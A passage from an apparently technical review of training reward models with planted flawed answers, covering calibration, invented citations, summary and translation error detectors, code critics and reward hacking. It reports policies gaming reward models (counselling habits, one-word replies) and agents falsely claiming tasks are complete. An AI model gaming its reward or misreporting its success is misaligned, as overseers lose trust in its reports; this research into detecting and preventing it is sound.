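One way to teach both sides is to use the same answer with different levels of confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, first showed that reward models favoured "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2" after the same answer, whether the answer was good or bad. They then made four versions of each preference pair by adding a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to the chosen and the rejected answer. Writing $y^{h}$ and $y^{l}$ for an answer with high and low confidence, the loss is

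$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_c^{h}) - r(y_c^{l})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_r^{l}) - r(y_r^{h})\big)$$

The synthetic flawed answers here are good answers that express too little confidence and bad answers that express too much. If the reward model gives high confidence the same bonus $b$ everywhere, the loss is $-\log\sigma(b) - \log\sigma(-b)$, which is lowest at $b = 0$, so a general preference for or against confidence doesn't help. To reduce the loss further, the model has to reward confidence in good answers and penalise it in bad ones.

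Leng and colleagues retrained existing reward models this way and used them to train policies. The table shows averages over six question-answering datasets when the policies answered without writing out their reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, in percentage points.

| Policy training | Llama-3-8B: calibration error | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Mistral-7B: calibration error | Mistral-7B: accuracy |
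|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 41.1 | 54.1% | 40.1 | 55.7% |
| Ordinary reward model, some prompts ask for confidence | 45.9 | 53.8% | 41.1 | 55.4% |
| Retrained reward model, same prompts | 37.5 | 54.4% | 32.7 | 55.7% |
| Ordinary reward model, adjusted scores | 33.4 | 53.6% | 35.3 | 55.1% |

The retrained reward models lowered calibration error by more than 8 points compared with ordinary reward models on the same prompts, without reducing accuracy. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the policies scored as well as those from standard training.

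But stated confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were correct. For Llama, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 56% of the time (counting ties as half), up from 51% with the ordinary reward model. For Mistral, the figure fell from 54% to 52%. Most of the improvement therefore came from lower confidence overall.

The method in the last row of the table needed no flawed answers. When a prompt asked for a stated confidence level, the program removed that statement from the response, scored the bare answer and compared the score with a running average. It then added a bonus for high confidence if the answer scored above the average and a penalty if it scored below. This worked better than the retrained reward model for Llama and slightly worse for Mistral, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour synthetic training data.

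Later reward models still have this weakness. Fein and colleagues tested five, and in each the rank correlation between the confidence level the model preferred and whether it ranked the question correctly was at most 0.35. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model. It lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, which had been fairly well calibrated, but a weaker edit avoided that loss.

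### Invented citations and false authority

The evidence is weakest for false authority. The fine-tuning data in *HARVE* included 18 pairs with invented sources, and accuracy on the whole false-authority category rose from 75% to 80%. The two models that usually preferred invented sources gained about 5 and 7 points in that category from fine-tuning, compared with about 24 and 18 from editing the reward head.

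Part of even this small gain could come from a simpler rule, such as penalizing all citations. In the paper's printed example, a tenant asks how to resist eviction. The good answer cites no authorities, while the flawed one adds a Pennsylvania case and a California statute. In the training pairs, answers with invented sources were also 36 to 44 tokens longer on average, depending on how the model splits words. A reward model that penalizes all citations would pass many such tests, and it would also do well on answers padded with unsupportive citations. The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 scored above 93% on both citation defects but only 46% on answers that omit part of a legal test, so its high scores may reflect penalizing citations more than legal knowledge.

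The opposite rule, that more citations are better, is just as easy to learn. Naboulsi's simple preference model favoured post-trained models' answers, largely because they contained more citations. When Naboulsi compared only answers with equal numbers of citations, the preference almost vanished, with 856 of the 904 pairs tied. Plausible author names and journal titles had added very little. For an evaluator like this, the useful training pairs would have the same number of citations in both answers, real in the chosen one and invented in the rejected one.

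It is less clear whether a reward model could learn to tell real citations from invented ones without looking them up. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of an 8-billion-parameter language model as it processed citations it had written itself. On questions outside the training set, the classifier ranked a fabricated citation as more suspicious than a real one 88.6% of the time. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. This suggests that a reward model built on a language model might learn to recognise invented citations, but would need examples of them. The study covered only one model's own citations, and those invented by other models may be harder to spot.

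Developers know that the citations they plant are false, but natural false citations are much harder to collect. When Naboulsi checked 50 citations by hand, automatic database searches matched the human verdict only 46% of the time. A language model with web access raised the agreement to 96%, but on a more difficult sample, 22% of the citations it labeled as fabricated were real. With that many wrong labels, the best margin for pairs a reward model can't tell apart is only about 1.3.

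Nobody seems to have published a reward model trained mainly on invented citations, either for ordinary chatbots or for research agents, which search for documents and write reports with references. Developers of research agents check the citations during training instead. In *DR Tulu* (2025), an agent may cite only documents it has retrieved. A program calculates the share of cited document identifiers that exist, so if an agent invents one of four, it scores 0.75. A judge model then compares each claim with the cited text and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar check and gives 60% of the citation reward for support for the claims and 40% for correct structure.

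These checks can also be exploited. An agent could cite every document it found to make sure it includes the right ones. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking" and has the judge penalize irrelevant citations. It also gives the agent a separate reward for declining to answer, so the agent has an alternative to failing or inventing support. All three methods depend on a stored set of retrieved documents, which doesn't exist when a chatbot cites a book or a court case from memory.

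## Do lessons from planted errors carry over to the errors models really make?

On news summaries, a detector trained on planted errors has scored above 90% on new planted errors but no better than chance on real ones. In other tasks, the lessons carried over at least in part. Planted errors also have the advantage that their labels are usually right.

### Two ways for the lesson to fail

Developers tend to plant the errors that are easy to plant. In the Denver answer, that means a swapped number. A model that gets the question wrong by itself may instead write that water boils at about 95 °C in Denver because thin air carries heat away faster, which gives the right number and the wrong cause. If $q_k$ is the share of errors of type $k$ in a test and $d_k$ is the chance that a detector catches an error of that type, its overall detection rate is

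$$D = \sum_k q_k\, d_k$$

Suppose a detector catches 98% of swapped numbers but only 20% of wrong causes. In a planted test set where 95% of the errors are swapped numbers and the rest are wrong causes, it catches 94% of all errors. In a set of natural errors where 70% are wrong causes and the other 30% are swapped numbers, it catches 43%.

A developer could repair this by planting more wrong causes, but $d_k$ may also differ between the two sets. A program plants errors at random places, whereas a model makes them where the wrong step looks right to it. The same step may look right to a reward model built on a similar language model, and changing the mix of planted errors would not help with that.

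Natural errors have a different problem. Somebody has to find them, and annotators can disagree about what is wrong. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tried to have crowd workers mark factual errors in machine-written summaries but gave up because the workers agreed too little. They cite earlier work that needed 12 judgements per example to reach an agreement (kappa) of 0.75. Experts disagree in law as they do in medicine. In a fifth of the sentences that Recchia and colleagues took from AI-written legal arguments, only one of three attorneys saw a problem. A developer who plants an error knows where it is and so avoids many wrong labels.

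### Corrupted sentences and real summaries

Kryściński and colleagues trained their classifier, FactCC, only on planted errors. They took single sentences from news articles and made false versions by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing a "not". For true examples, they used the original sentences and paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back. This gave just over a million examples, about half of them false. They chose these edits after finding that most errors in the real summaries they studied involved names, numbers and pronouns.

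FactCC's developers tested it on 503 summary sentences that ten models had written, and labelled the sentences themselves. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and on false sentences, was 74%. The same kind of model reached only about 52% when trained on existing datasets for logical inference or fact-checking, so planted errors from the same task were much more useful than labelled examples from related tasks.

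The result looks weaker when true and false sentences are counted separately. According to *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022), only 62 of the 503 sentences were false. Together with FactCC's published F1 score of 0.51, this implies that FactCC caught 36 of the 62 and wrongly flagged 43 true sentences. Most of the sentences it got wrong involved common-sense errors by the summarisation models, which people spot easily but nobody had a rule for planting.

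Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, measured the gap directly. They trained three types of detector on FactCC's edits and on a second kind of planted error, the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model. That output is more likely to contain mistakes like those models make. They did this for two news datasets. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article, while XSum summaries compress it into one heavily reworded sentence. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the three detectors.

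| Planted errors | Dataset | New planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's edits | CNN/Daily Mail | 95–96% | 72–77% |
| Poor paraphrases | CNN/Daily Mail | 91–98% | 64–72% |
| FactCC's edits | XSum | 94–96% | 51–54% |
| Poor paraphrases | XSum | 96–98% | 52–54% |

On XSum, every detector performed close to chance. One reason is that 60% of the errors Goyal and Durrett examined in XSum summaries added information that was not in the article. FactCC's swaps take the replacement name or number from the article, so they can't produce errors of this type. But detectors trained on poor paraphrases, which can add new information, did no better, so there must be other reasons.

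Training on 2,000 real XSum summaries with human labels worked much better than training on the 40,000 to 50,000 examples with planted errors. The best detector trained on the real summaries reached 79% using labels that marked the unsupported words, compared with 66% for a detector trained only on a verdict for each whole summary.

Real errors did not transfer everywhere either, and matching the type of summary mattered more than matching the model that wrote it. On CNN/Daily Mail, the best detector trained on XSum's human labels scored only 56%, compared with 77% from training on planted errors. Within XSum, however, errors from some summarisation models could substitute for those from another. Adding 200 labelled summaries from the model under test to 2,000 from other models made no consistent difference.

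Goyal and Durrett also found that, during training, accuracy rose steadily on planted CNN/Daily Mail errors but fluctuated on real ones. A developer who chooses the final version of a detector by its score on planted errors may therefore choose one that detects real errors poorly. These detectors had only 110 million parameters, and current reward models would score higher on both tests, but the reason for testing on real errors still applies.

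### When a program can copy the real failure exactly

An empty answer is the same whether a program or a model produced it. For failures like this, planted and natural errors are nearly identical, which helps explain a more successful case from machine translation.

Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model to score translations from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Most of the training data were human ratings of real translations, which seldom include empty output or fluent text on another subject. The researchers used simple rules to create such failures and assigned scores of 25 for an empty translation, 5 to 25 for missing text, and 1 for a missing final punctuation mark. Unlike preference pairs, these scores also show how bad each flaw is.

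Each type of planted example appeared only once for every 100 ordinary ones in the first stage of training, and once for every 5,000 in the second. The table shows how often the metric scored the original translation higher than a damaged one. All versions trained on non-expert ratings in the first stage and expert ratings in the second, but the middle version also kept some non-expert ratings in the second stage.

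| Planted failure | Human ratings | More non-expert ratings | Human ratings and planted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 51.4% | 53.6% | 94.1% |
| Unrelated but fluent text | 81.0% | 92.1% | 99.1% |
| Missing text | 68.8% | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| Repeated translation | 87.6% | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| Missing final punctuation | 83.7% | 85.6% | 85.0% |

Without planted examples, the metric scored a translation above an empty output only slightly more often than chance, and extra human ratings hardly helped. Planted examples fixed most of that problem but made little difference to how well the metric detected missing punctuation. Juraska and colleagues suspect that wrong labels were the cause, because they had made the punctuation examples from reference translations that they assumed were otherwise perfect. Planted examples also improved detection of repeated translations, which the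 researchers had left out of the training data. This suggests some transfer to a defect absent from training, although additional human ratings produced a larger gain.

All of these tests use planted failures. On real translations, adding planted examples changed the metric's agreement with expert rankings of individual translations by at most about 0.6 points in either direction. Each result comes from one training run, so differences of that size mean little. The planted examples apparently did no harm, but they did not make the metric better at judging the ordinary mistakes of translation systems. An average over ordinary translations would also barely change if the metric improved on failures that almost never occur in them. Such failures matter more when a policy is trained against the metric, because the policy may learn to produce them.

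### The same error in a different place

If planted errors fail because they are the wrong kind, a developer could study a model's own mistakes and copy them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) did this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They wanted small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes while solving four-digit multiplication problems and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

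Researchers first trained models on correct solutions and looked at the errors they still made, such as adding a carry that wasn't there. Then they wrote a program that planted similar errors. A fifth of the new training solutions contained one to four of these errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction but not the error.

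To test whether planted multiplication errors match natural ones, the researchers collected 100 solutions with natural errors from each of three models, then drew 10,000 planted errors for the same step in each solution. For 95% to 99% of the natural errors, at least one planted error matched exactly. Many of these matches came up often. In about 70% of the cases from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the program had a greater than 15% chance of producing the exact natural error.

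The skill of recognising and correcting planted errors still did not transfer well to natural ones. In multiplication, the trained Gemma model recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Qwen recognised 100% of planted errors and 78% of natural ones, but the share it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time. On Sudoku, Qwen's recognition rate fell from 94% to 8%, though the researchers did not measure how well the planted errors covered the natural ones there. Final accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

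The planted errors included errors almost identical to the natural ones, so the content of the errors can't explain the failure in multiplication. The context probably matters. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation leads to the wrong result, so a model that repeats the calculation is likely to get the same result and miss the error.

This experiment trains policies, not reward models, so it can't show that a reward model would fail in the same way. A reward model reads finished solutions and only has to score a flawed one lower than a correct one, without interrupting itself or finding the right step. It may also miss different errors than the policy does, although developers sometimes start both from the same model. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were narrow. The study does show that transfer isn't guaranteed even when the planted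 errors themselves closely match natural ones. A developer who has matched them still needs to test the reward model on a policy's own mistakes, in the solutions where it made them.

### Inserted and natural bugs in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reports a more encouraging result from OpenAI. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes reviews of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They were also asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several reviews of the altered code, and a reward model learned to predict the ratings. The inserted bug gives the raters something definite to look for when they compare reviews, rather than serving to label the code as rejected.

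The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones that contractors had caught while rating ChatGPT's answers. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. Although most of the training data contained inserted bugs, CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than ChatGPT on both sets. Raters preferred model-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for natural bugs. The smaller lead on natural bugs does not necessarily mean that the critic was worse at finding them, since those bugs were easier for the human reviewers to spot.

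A set of natural bugs that people have caught leaves out the ones everybody missed, and those may be the bugs that most help a policy score highly. CriticGPT did find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that raters had called flawless. Most of these answers were not about code, so some of what it had learned carried over to other tasks.

McAleese and colleagues also collected ratings for reviews of unmodified code. The raters agreed less often on these reviews, and critics trained on them performed worse. This supports planting errors, because unmodified code gave a poorer training signal even though it was closer to what the critic would meet in use. The researchers also trained models to tell edited code from unedited code, to check whether editing left detectable traces. Small models struggled, but larger ones did steadily better, so a large reward model may detect traces that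 a small one can't.

### Planted errors against noisy labels

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, compared equal numbers of planted and model-labelled errors. Their critic judges whether the next action of an AI agent operating a phone, browser or desktop computer is right. They planted errors by altering correct actions from existing recordings, using rules based on common failures. In the altered versions, the agent typed before clicking on the text field, chose the wrong button, stopped before the task was finished, or carried on from an unexpected screen without going back.

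The comparison used two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, both trained on 50,000 correct actions. One version was also trained on 50,000 planted errors, and the other on 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had marked as wrong. The test contained 738 actions that a model had proposed and human experts had judged, so its errors were natural. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores, assuming that F1 treats correct actions as the positive class.

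| Wrong actions used in training | Accuracy | F1 | Correct actions approved | Wrong actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 58.3% | 66.2% | 302 | 128 |
| Marked by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 67.3% | 339 | 70 |
| Planted | 60.0% | 69.4% | 334 | 109 |

Of the two kinds of training, planted errors produced the better critic, which judged 34 more of the 738 test actions correctly. Wu, Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to wrong labels from GPT-4o, which is plausible because GPT-4o judged only 62% of the test actions correctly. The better critic beat the untrained model by only 13 actions, which could be chance. Both kinds of training also made the critic more lenient, so it rejected fewer wrong actions than before, which makes it less useful for catching a policy's mistakes.

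Ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset of about 310,000 examples did not fix this. The critic rejected 125 wrong actions after that stage. Further training with reinforcement learning on the same data raised that number to 186 and overall accuracy to 68.0%. The critic could therefore learn from planted errors to catch real mistakes, but it needed reinforcement learning to do so.

Newer work suggests that natural errors are becoming easier to use. In *OSReward* (July 2026), Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 judge models on 1,019 complete runs by computer-using agents. Three annotators labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The labelling took about 800 hours, which shows how much work reliable labels for natural errors can require.

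The judges shared a tendency to believe agents that declared a task complete when they had failed. They made this mistake far more often than they marked a completed task as failed. On the 284 hardest runs, the average judge scored 52% and the best scored below 70%, although the annotators themselves had disagreed on most of these runs. One of the *OS-Oracle* rules cuts a recording short and adds a "finished" action, which imitates the failure but not the agent's convincing account of its success.

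Sun and colleagues then trained their own judges on nearly 100,000 labelled runs by real agents, without new human annotation. They chose the labelling method based on what they had learned about the existing judges' mistakes, and added a training stage aimed at false claims of success. The resulting models came close to the most reliable commercial judges at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost, and the reduced leniency carried over to other benchmarks. The GPT-4o result in *OS-Oracle* may therefore be due more to the labelling model than to the use of natural errors. Sun and colleagues did not compare their data with planted errors, so it is unclear which would now work better for the same effort.

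### Reward models for mathematics tutors

*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) reports the test closest to ordinary reward modelling. A good tutor should help a student find a mistake without simply giving the answer. The researchers started with real replies by human and AI tutors that people had rated on eight qualities. They used a weighted sum of these ratings to form 2,979 training pairs.

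They then had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite replies, improving weak ones and degrading good ones, usually in one respect at a time. As with RMBoost's rewrites, only the degraded replies are synthetic flawed answers. The improved replies are paired with natural negatives, so comparing the two groups is a small test of planted against natural flaws.

The labels were good, and two annotators agreed with 97% and 92% of the rankings in a sample of the rewritten pairs. When Claude chose between two existing replies, it matched human preferences at most 66% of the time. The rewritten pairs were probably easier to judge, but the gap suggests that a model can make a reply better or worse on request more reliably than it can rank two existing replies.

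Petukhova and Kochmar trained reward models with 0.5 billion parameters and tested them on 414 human-judged pairs of real replies. The existing pairs alone gave an accuracy of 68%. Adding one group of rewritten pairs at a time gave these results:

| Quality that Claude changed | Improved replies added | Degraded replies added |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the mistake | 74% | Not reported |
| Addressing the core misunderstanding | 74% | 71% |
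| Clarity and coherence | 69% | 73% |
| Step-by-step help | 69% | 71% |
| Not revealing the answer | Not used | 67% |

For the three qualities with both results, the average was 71% with improved replies and 72% with degraded ones. That difference is about four test pairs, so there is no sign here that the model learned less about real replies from planted flaws than from natural ones. Adding pairs in which the rejected reply was factually wrong or poor overall gave 70%. Adding replies that Claude had improved in every respect gave between 67% and 72%, depending on what they were paired with.

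In the study, a reward model trained only on the 11,346 rewritten pairs, both improvements and degradations, reached 69%. It judged real replies as well as a model trained on real replies, though it had almost four times as many training pairs. Only about 30% of the two models' mistakes overlapped, which suggests that they had learned different things, but combining all the data did not raise the score above 69%. The study did not train a model on all the improvements alone or all the degradations alone.

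The two results of 74% are less secure than they look. Each was significantly better than the result from the existing pairs alone (p = 0.018 and p = 0.047), but the researchers tried 14 combinations and picked the best on the same test set. If none of the groups had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.018 would be about one in five. The gains also mostly disappeared in larger models. Models with 1.5 billion and 2 billion parameters both scored 69% before the same two groups were added. With them, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 69% and 70%, and the 2-billion-parameter model scored 68% and 70%.

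## What happens when a policy is optimised against the retrained reward model?

Adding bad answers to a reward model's training data has produced better policies and delayed reward hacking, but hasn't reliably prevented it. The clearest gains appear under mild optimisation. In a longer run, Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on behaviours that a policy had exploited, and a new policy hacked the retrained model too.

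### Why accuracy can't replace this test

Training a policy against a reward model makes overrated answers more common. A mistake that hardly affects the reward model's accuracy on a test set can therefore affect most of the policy's answers.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's answers has a defect, and the reward model scores these answers half a point above the rest, which all score the same. If a tester pairs the answers at random, only about one pair in 500 contains a defective answer, so the mistake changes accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

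Reinforcement learning has a much larger effect. According to the earlier formula for the optimal policy, it multiplies the odds of a defective answer by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$, a value researchers use, the factor is about 22,000, and 96% of the trained policy's answers have the defect.

The table ranks the usual tests by how much pressure they put on the reward model, using the same example.

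| Test | What the reward model scores | Answers with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | Answers that a tester collected in advance | 0.1% (unchanged) |
| Best-of-8 | Eight answers per prompt from the starting policy | 0.8% |
| Best-of-64 | 64 answers per prompt from the starting policy | 6.2% |
| DPO on the reward model's labels | A few answers per prompt from the starting policy | Depends on the training |
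| Long reinforcement learning | New answers from the changing policy at every step | Up to 96% |

For DPO, the policy writes a few answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on these pairs. With five answers per prompt, about 0.5% of the chosen answers would have the defect. DPO changes the policy itself, so a habit that gets answers chosen on some prompts can spread to others. But the reward model never scores the new answers that the changed policy would write. In long reinforcement learning, the reward model does score these new answers, so the policy builds each new exploit on earlier ones that scored well.

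Benchmark accuracy predicts well how a reward model will do in milder tests, such as picking the best of several answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

The same scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 of the reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed similarly, about as well as a comparable DPO model that averaged 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models were much less useful because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been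 trained on different prompts. The researchers kept the best version of each policy, so these results don't show how soon performance began to decline.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, also found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained against it. Equally accurate reward models could produce quite different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one possible reason. Benchmarks usually contain answers from other models, whereas training depends on how the reward model scores the policy's own answers.

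### RRM: good answers to the wrong prompt

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) got the most favourable results in *RRM*, where they made rejected answers by pairing unedited good answers with the wrong prompts. For example, a helpful answer about renewing a passport becomes a bad one if the user asked about boiling water in Denver. This method takes almost no effort, and the labels are nearly always right.

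For each prompt, the researchers combined the chosen and rejected answers with the two answers from each of two other prompts. These six answers make 15 pairs, one of which is the original. In eight of the new pairs, an answer to the prompt is labelled better than an answer to a different prompt. This holds even for the original rejected answer, since it at least addresses the question. In the other six, both answers belong to other prompts, so the pair is labelled a tie.

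The new pairs were meant to remove shortcuts such as length. In the original data, the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one in about 60% of pairs. Answers to other prompts have the same range of lengths and layouts as answers to the given prompt, so these features hardly predict the label in the new pairs.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised causal model, training on these pairs removes the influence of any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt. But the earlier objection to tie pairs with unrelated questions also applies here. The reward model could keep its length bias for on-topic answers, so the proof can't replace an experiment.

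An ordinary reward model was first trained from Gemma-2-9B on 700,000 preference pairs. It was then used to filter a random half of the new pairs, keeping those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million of 4.9 million pairs, which were combined with the original data to train the new reward model.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from Chat Hard, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suggest this is because shortcuts matter less in mathematics and code.

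They then compared policies on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one generated by GPT-4. The raw win rate tends to favour long answers, so the test also includes a length-controlled win rate, which removes the effect of length with a statistical model. Gemma-2-9B generated all the candidate answers for best-of-n selection. For DPO, it generated five answers to each training prompt, and the reward model labelled the best and the worst.

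| Reward model | Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best-of-8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best-of-8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | Best-of-64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best-of-64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
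| RRM without tie pairs | DPO | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

RRM won every comparison with the ordinary reward model, and its answers were much shorter. This suggests that RRM did not simply keep its length bias for on-topic answers. RRM's advantage also grew with more optimisation. Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 64 raised the length-controlled win rate by 15 points with RRM and by less than 4 with the ordinary reward model.

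RRM led by 11 to 22 points after the correction for length but by only 2 to 5 points in the raw comparison. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving similarly appealing answers in far fewer words.

ODIN, which trains separate scores for length and quality, needs no added bad answers. With DPO, it achieved more than three quarters of RRM's gain in length-controlled win rate, though its raw win rate was below that of the ordinary reward model. On MT-Bench, where a GPT-4 model rates answers out of 10, the DPO policies scored 7.27 with the ordinary reward model, 8.31 with RRM and 8.39 with ODIN. Leaving the tie pairs out of RRM's training data made little difference on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly raised its MT-Bench score, to 8.44, so the off-topic rejected answers must have produced most of RRM's gain.

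In another test, the researchers planted a shortcut in the training data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers. They trained both kinds of reward model on this data, then added the phrase at random to new candidate answers. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did, whether choosing among 8 candidates or 64.

Like Crome's best-of-n results, these improvements are real but were obtained under limited optimisation pressure. In both the best-of-n and the DPO tests, the reward model scored only answers from the starting policy. Liu and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning, where the policy could have learned to exploit a shortcut other than length.

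### Planted errors during reinforcement learning

*Cooper* uses planted errors during reinforcement learning itself. Its task is mathematics, and its reward model reads a reference answer alongside the policy's solution. At each training step, the method updates both the policy and the reward model:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm updates the policy using these scores.
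3. A program that compares final answers picks a solution it accepts as correct.
4. Another language model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and tries again if the program still accepts it.
5. The reward model trains on the correct and the damaged solution as a chosen and a rejected answer.

In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers the program accepted were correct, so it is a reliable source of chosen answers. But it accepted only 63% of all correct answers, and it often missed the others because it could not read an unusual format. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence that a rewritten solution is wrong. The program is probably less likely to reject a correct solution after rewriting, because the rewriting starts from a solution whose format it could read.

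The paper reports that this training beat both a fixed reward model and the program alone as a source of reward. Average accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose by only 0.54%, and the comparison with a fixed reward model doesn't show whether the gain came from the planted errors or from updating the reward model throughout training. The chosen solutions also come from the current policy, so the reward model trains on new correct answers as well as new wrong ones.

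Responses in this setting are also unusually easy to check because a reference answer is available. *Cooper*'s reward model and the hardened judge described earlier, where policies trained against it never collapsed in 20 runs, mainly have to compare results with that reference. Counselling and creative writing have no such reference answer.

### Retraining on what a policy had exploited

The retraining experiment by Baldo and colleagues is a harder test, and its result is the least favourable. They found the exploits with their own method, Dynalize, which penalises flaws in the policy's answers during training. Every five steps, a large language model reviews 32 recent answers and their reward scores for flaws that seem to raise the score, and adds a description of at most one new flaw to a list. A smaller judge model then checks every answer against the current list, and each match lowers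 the reward by 0.5.

In the counselling task, Dynalize found 20 such habits, including asking several questions at once, restating the client's words at length before asking anything, and explaining the science behind a simple exercise. When a policy trained on the reward model alone, more than 90% of its final replies showed at least one of these habits, and the average reply showed more than four.

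Much of the damage was to style. MindEval, the counselling benchmark, has five criteria, each rated on a six-point scale. The policy's rating for natural, unformulaic communication fell by 0.77 points between its best point and the last part of training, while its rating for clinical accuracy fell by 0.12.

To correct the reward model, the researchers paired replies that had at least one of these habits with clean replies to the same prompts. The original reward model had also scored each clean reply highly. The new pairs made up about a third of the training data.

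Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on the test set. The new pairs may have had little effect, or they may have fixed defects that the test set seldom contains. When the researchers trained a new policy against the retrained model, the policy's reward score kept rising, while its MindEval score rose at first and then fell, as before. The reward model was therefore still exploitable, which test accuracy alone could not have shown.

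Baldo and colleagues' lists of old and new exploits overlap considerably, although they describe the new exploits as mostly different. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists. At least five more of the 15 new entries describe old habits, such as long restatements and lectures about why a technique works. Retraining may therefore have failed to remove some of the exploits it targeted.

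However, the lists are an imperfect record. The language model that wrote them was told that stacked questions, excessive length and formulaic openings were typical exploits, which could explain part of the overlap. Dynalize was also already penalising each habit it found during the run that produced the new list, which may have pushed the policy towards other habits.

Two of the new exploits are very short replies, the opposite of the old ones. The policy ended some conversations with a single word, such as "Night.", and others with a brief, generic sign-off. More than half of the original 20 descriptions mention unnecessary length, so the rejected replies were probably longer than the chosen ones, and the new reward model may have learned to favour short replies in general.

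### How much the failed retraining shows

The way the researchers picked the pairs may have weakened the correction. They required each chosen reply to score above the 75th percentile under the original reward model, to ensure that it was good. But this also selects replies that benefit from the reward model's other biases. If the reward model gave extra points for a habit that wasn't on the list, the chosen replies would tend to have that habit, and training on them would reinforce it.

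The same rule probably made many pairs easy. Suppose the threshold refers to the top quarter of replies to the same prompt, and the rejected reply could come from anywhere in the range. The chosen reply would then score higher, on average, than 87.5% of the possible rejected ones, so the original reward model would already have ranked about that share of the pairs correctly. The real share may be lower, because the flawed replies had habits that the reward model favoured. Still, the rule didn't select for hard negatives, and a better test would have used flawed replies that the original reward model scored above clean ones.

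The experiment also covers only one task, and its reward model and training data are private, so other researchers can't easily check whether a different selection of pairs would have worked. The benchmark score comes from a language model judge. Two other judge models found a similar decline for the original policy, so the hacking itself doesn't seem to be an artefact of one judge.

Even with these limits, the result counts against using planted defects, since anything the reward model learned from them would first have to transfer to a policy's own replies. Their one possible advantage is that an edited copy can isolate a single defect, whereas two separate replies to a prompt differ in many ways. The experiment doesn't test whether this would have helped.

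Dynalize, which penalises exploits during training, worked better than retraining the reward model. With the original reward model, the policy's final MindEval score was 3.80 with Dynalize and 3.37 without it. Using Dynalize with the retrained reward model also led to better counselling. Dynalize can respond to a new exploit within a few steps, while a fixed reward model can't. But it can penalise an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it, and a judge model has to check every answer.

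### Retraining more than once

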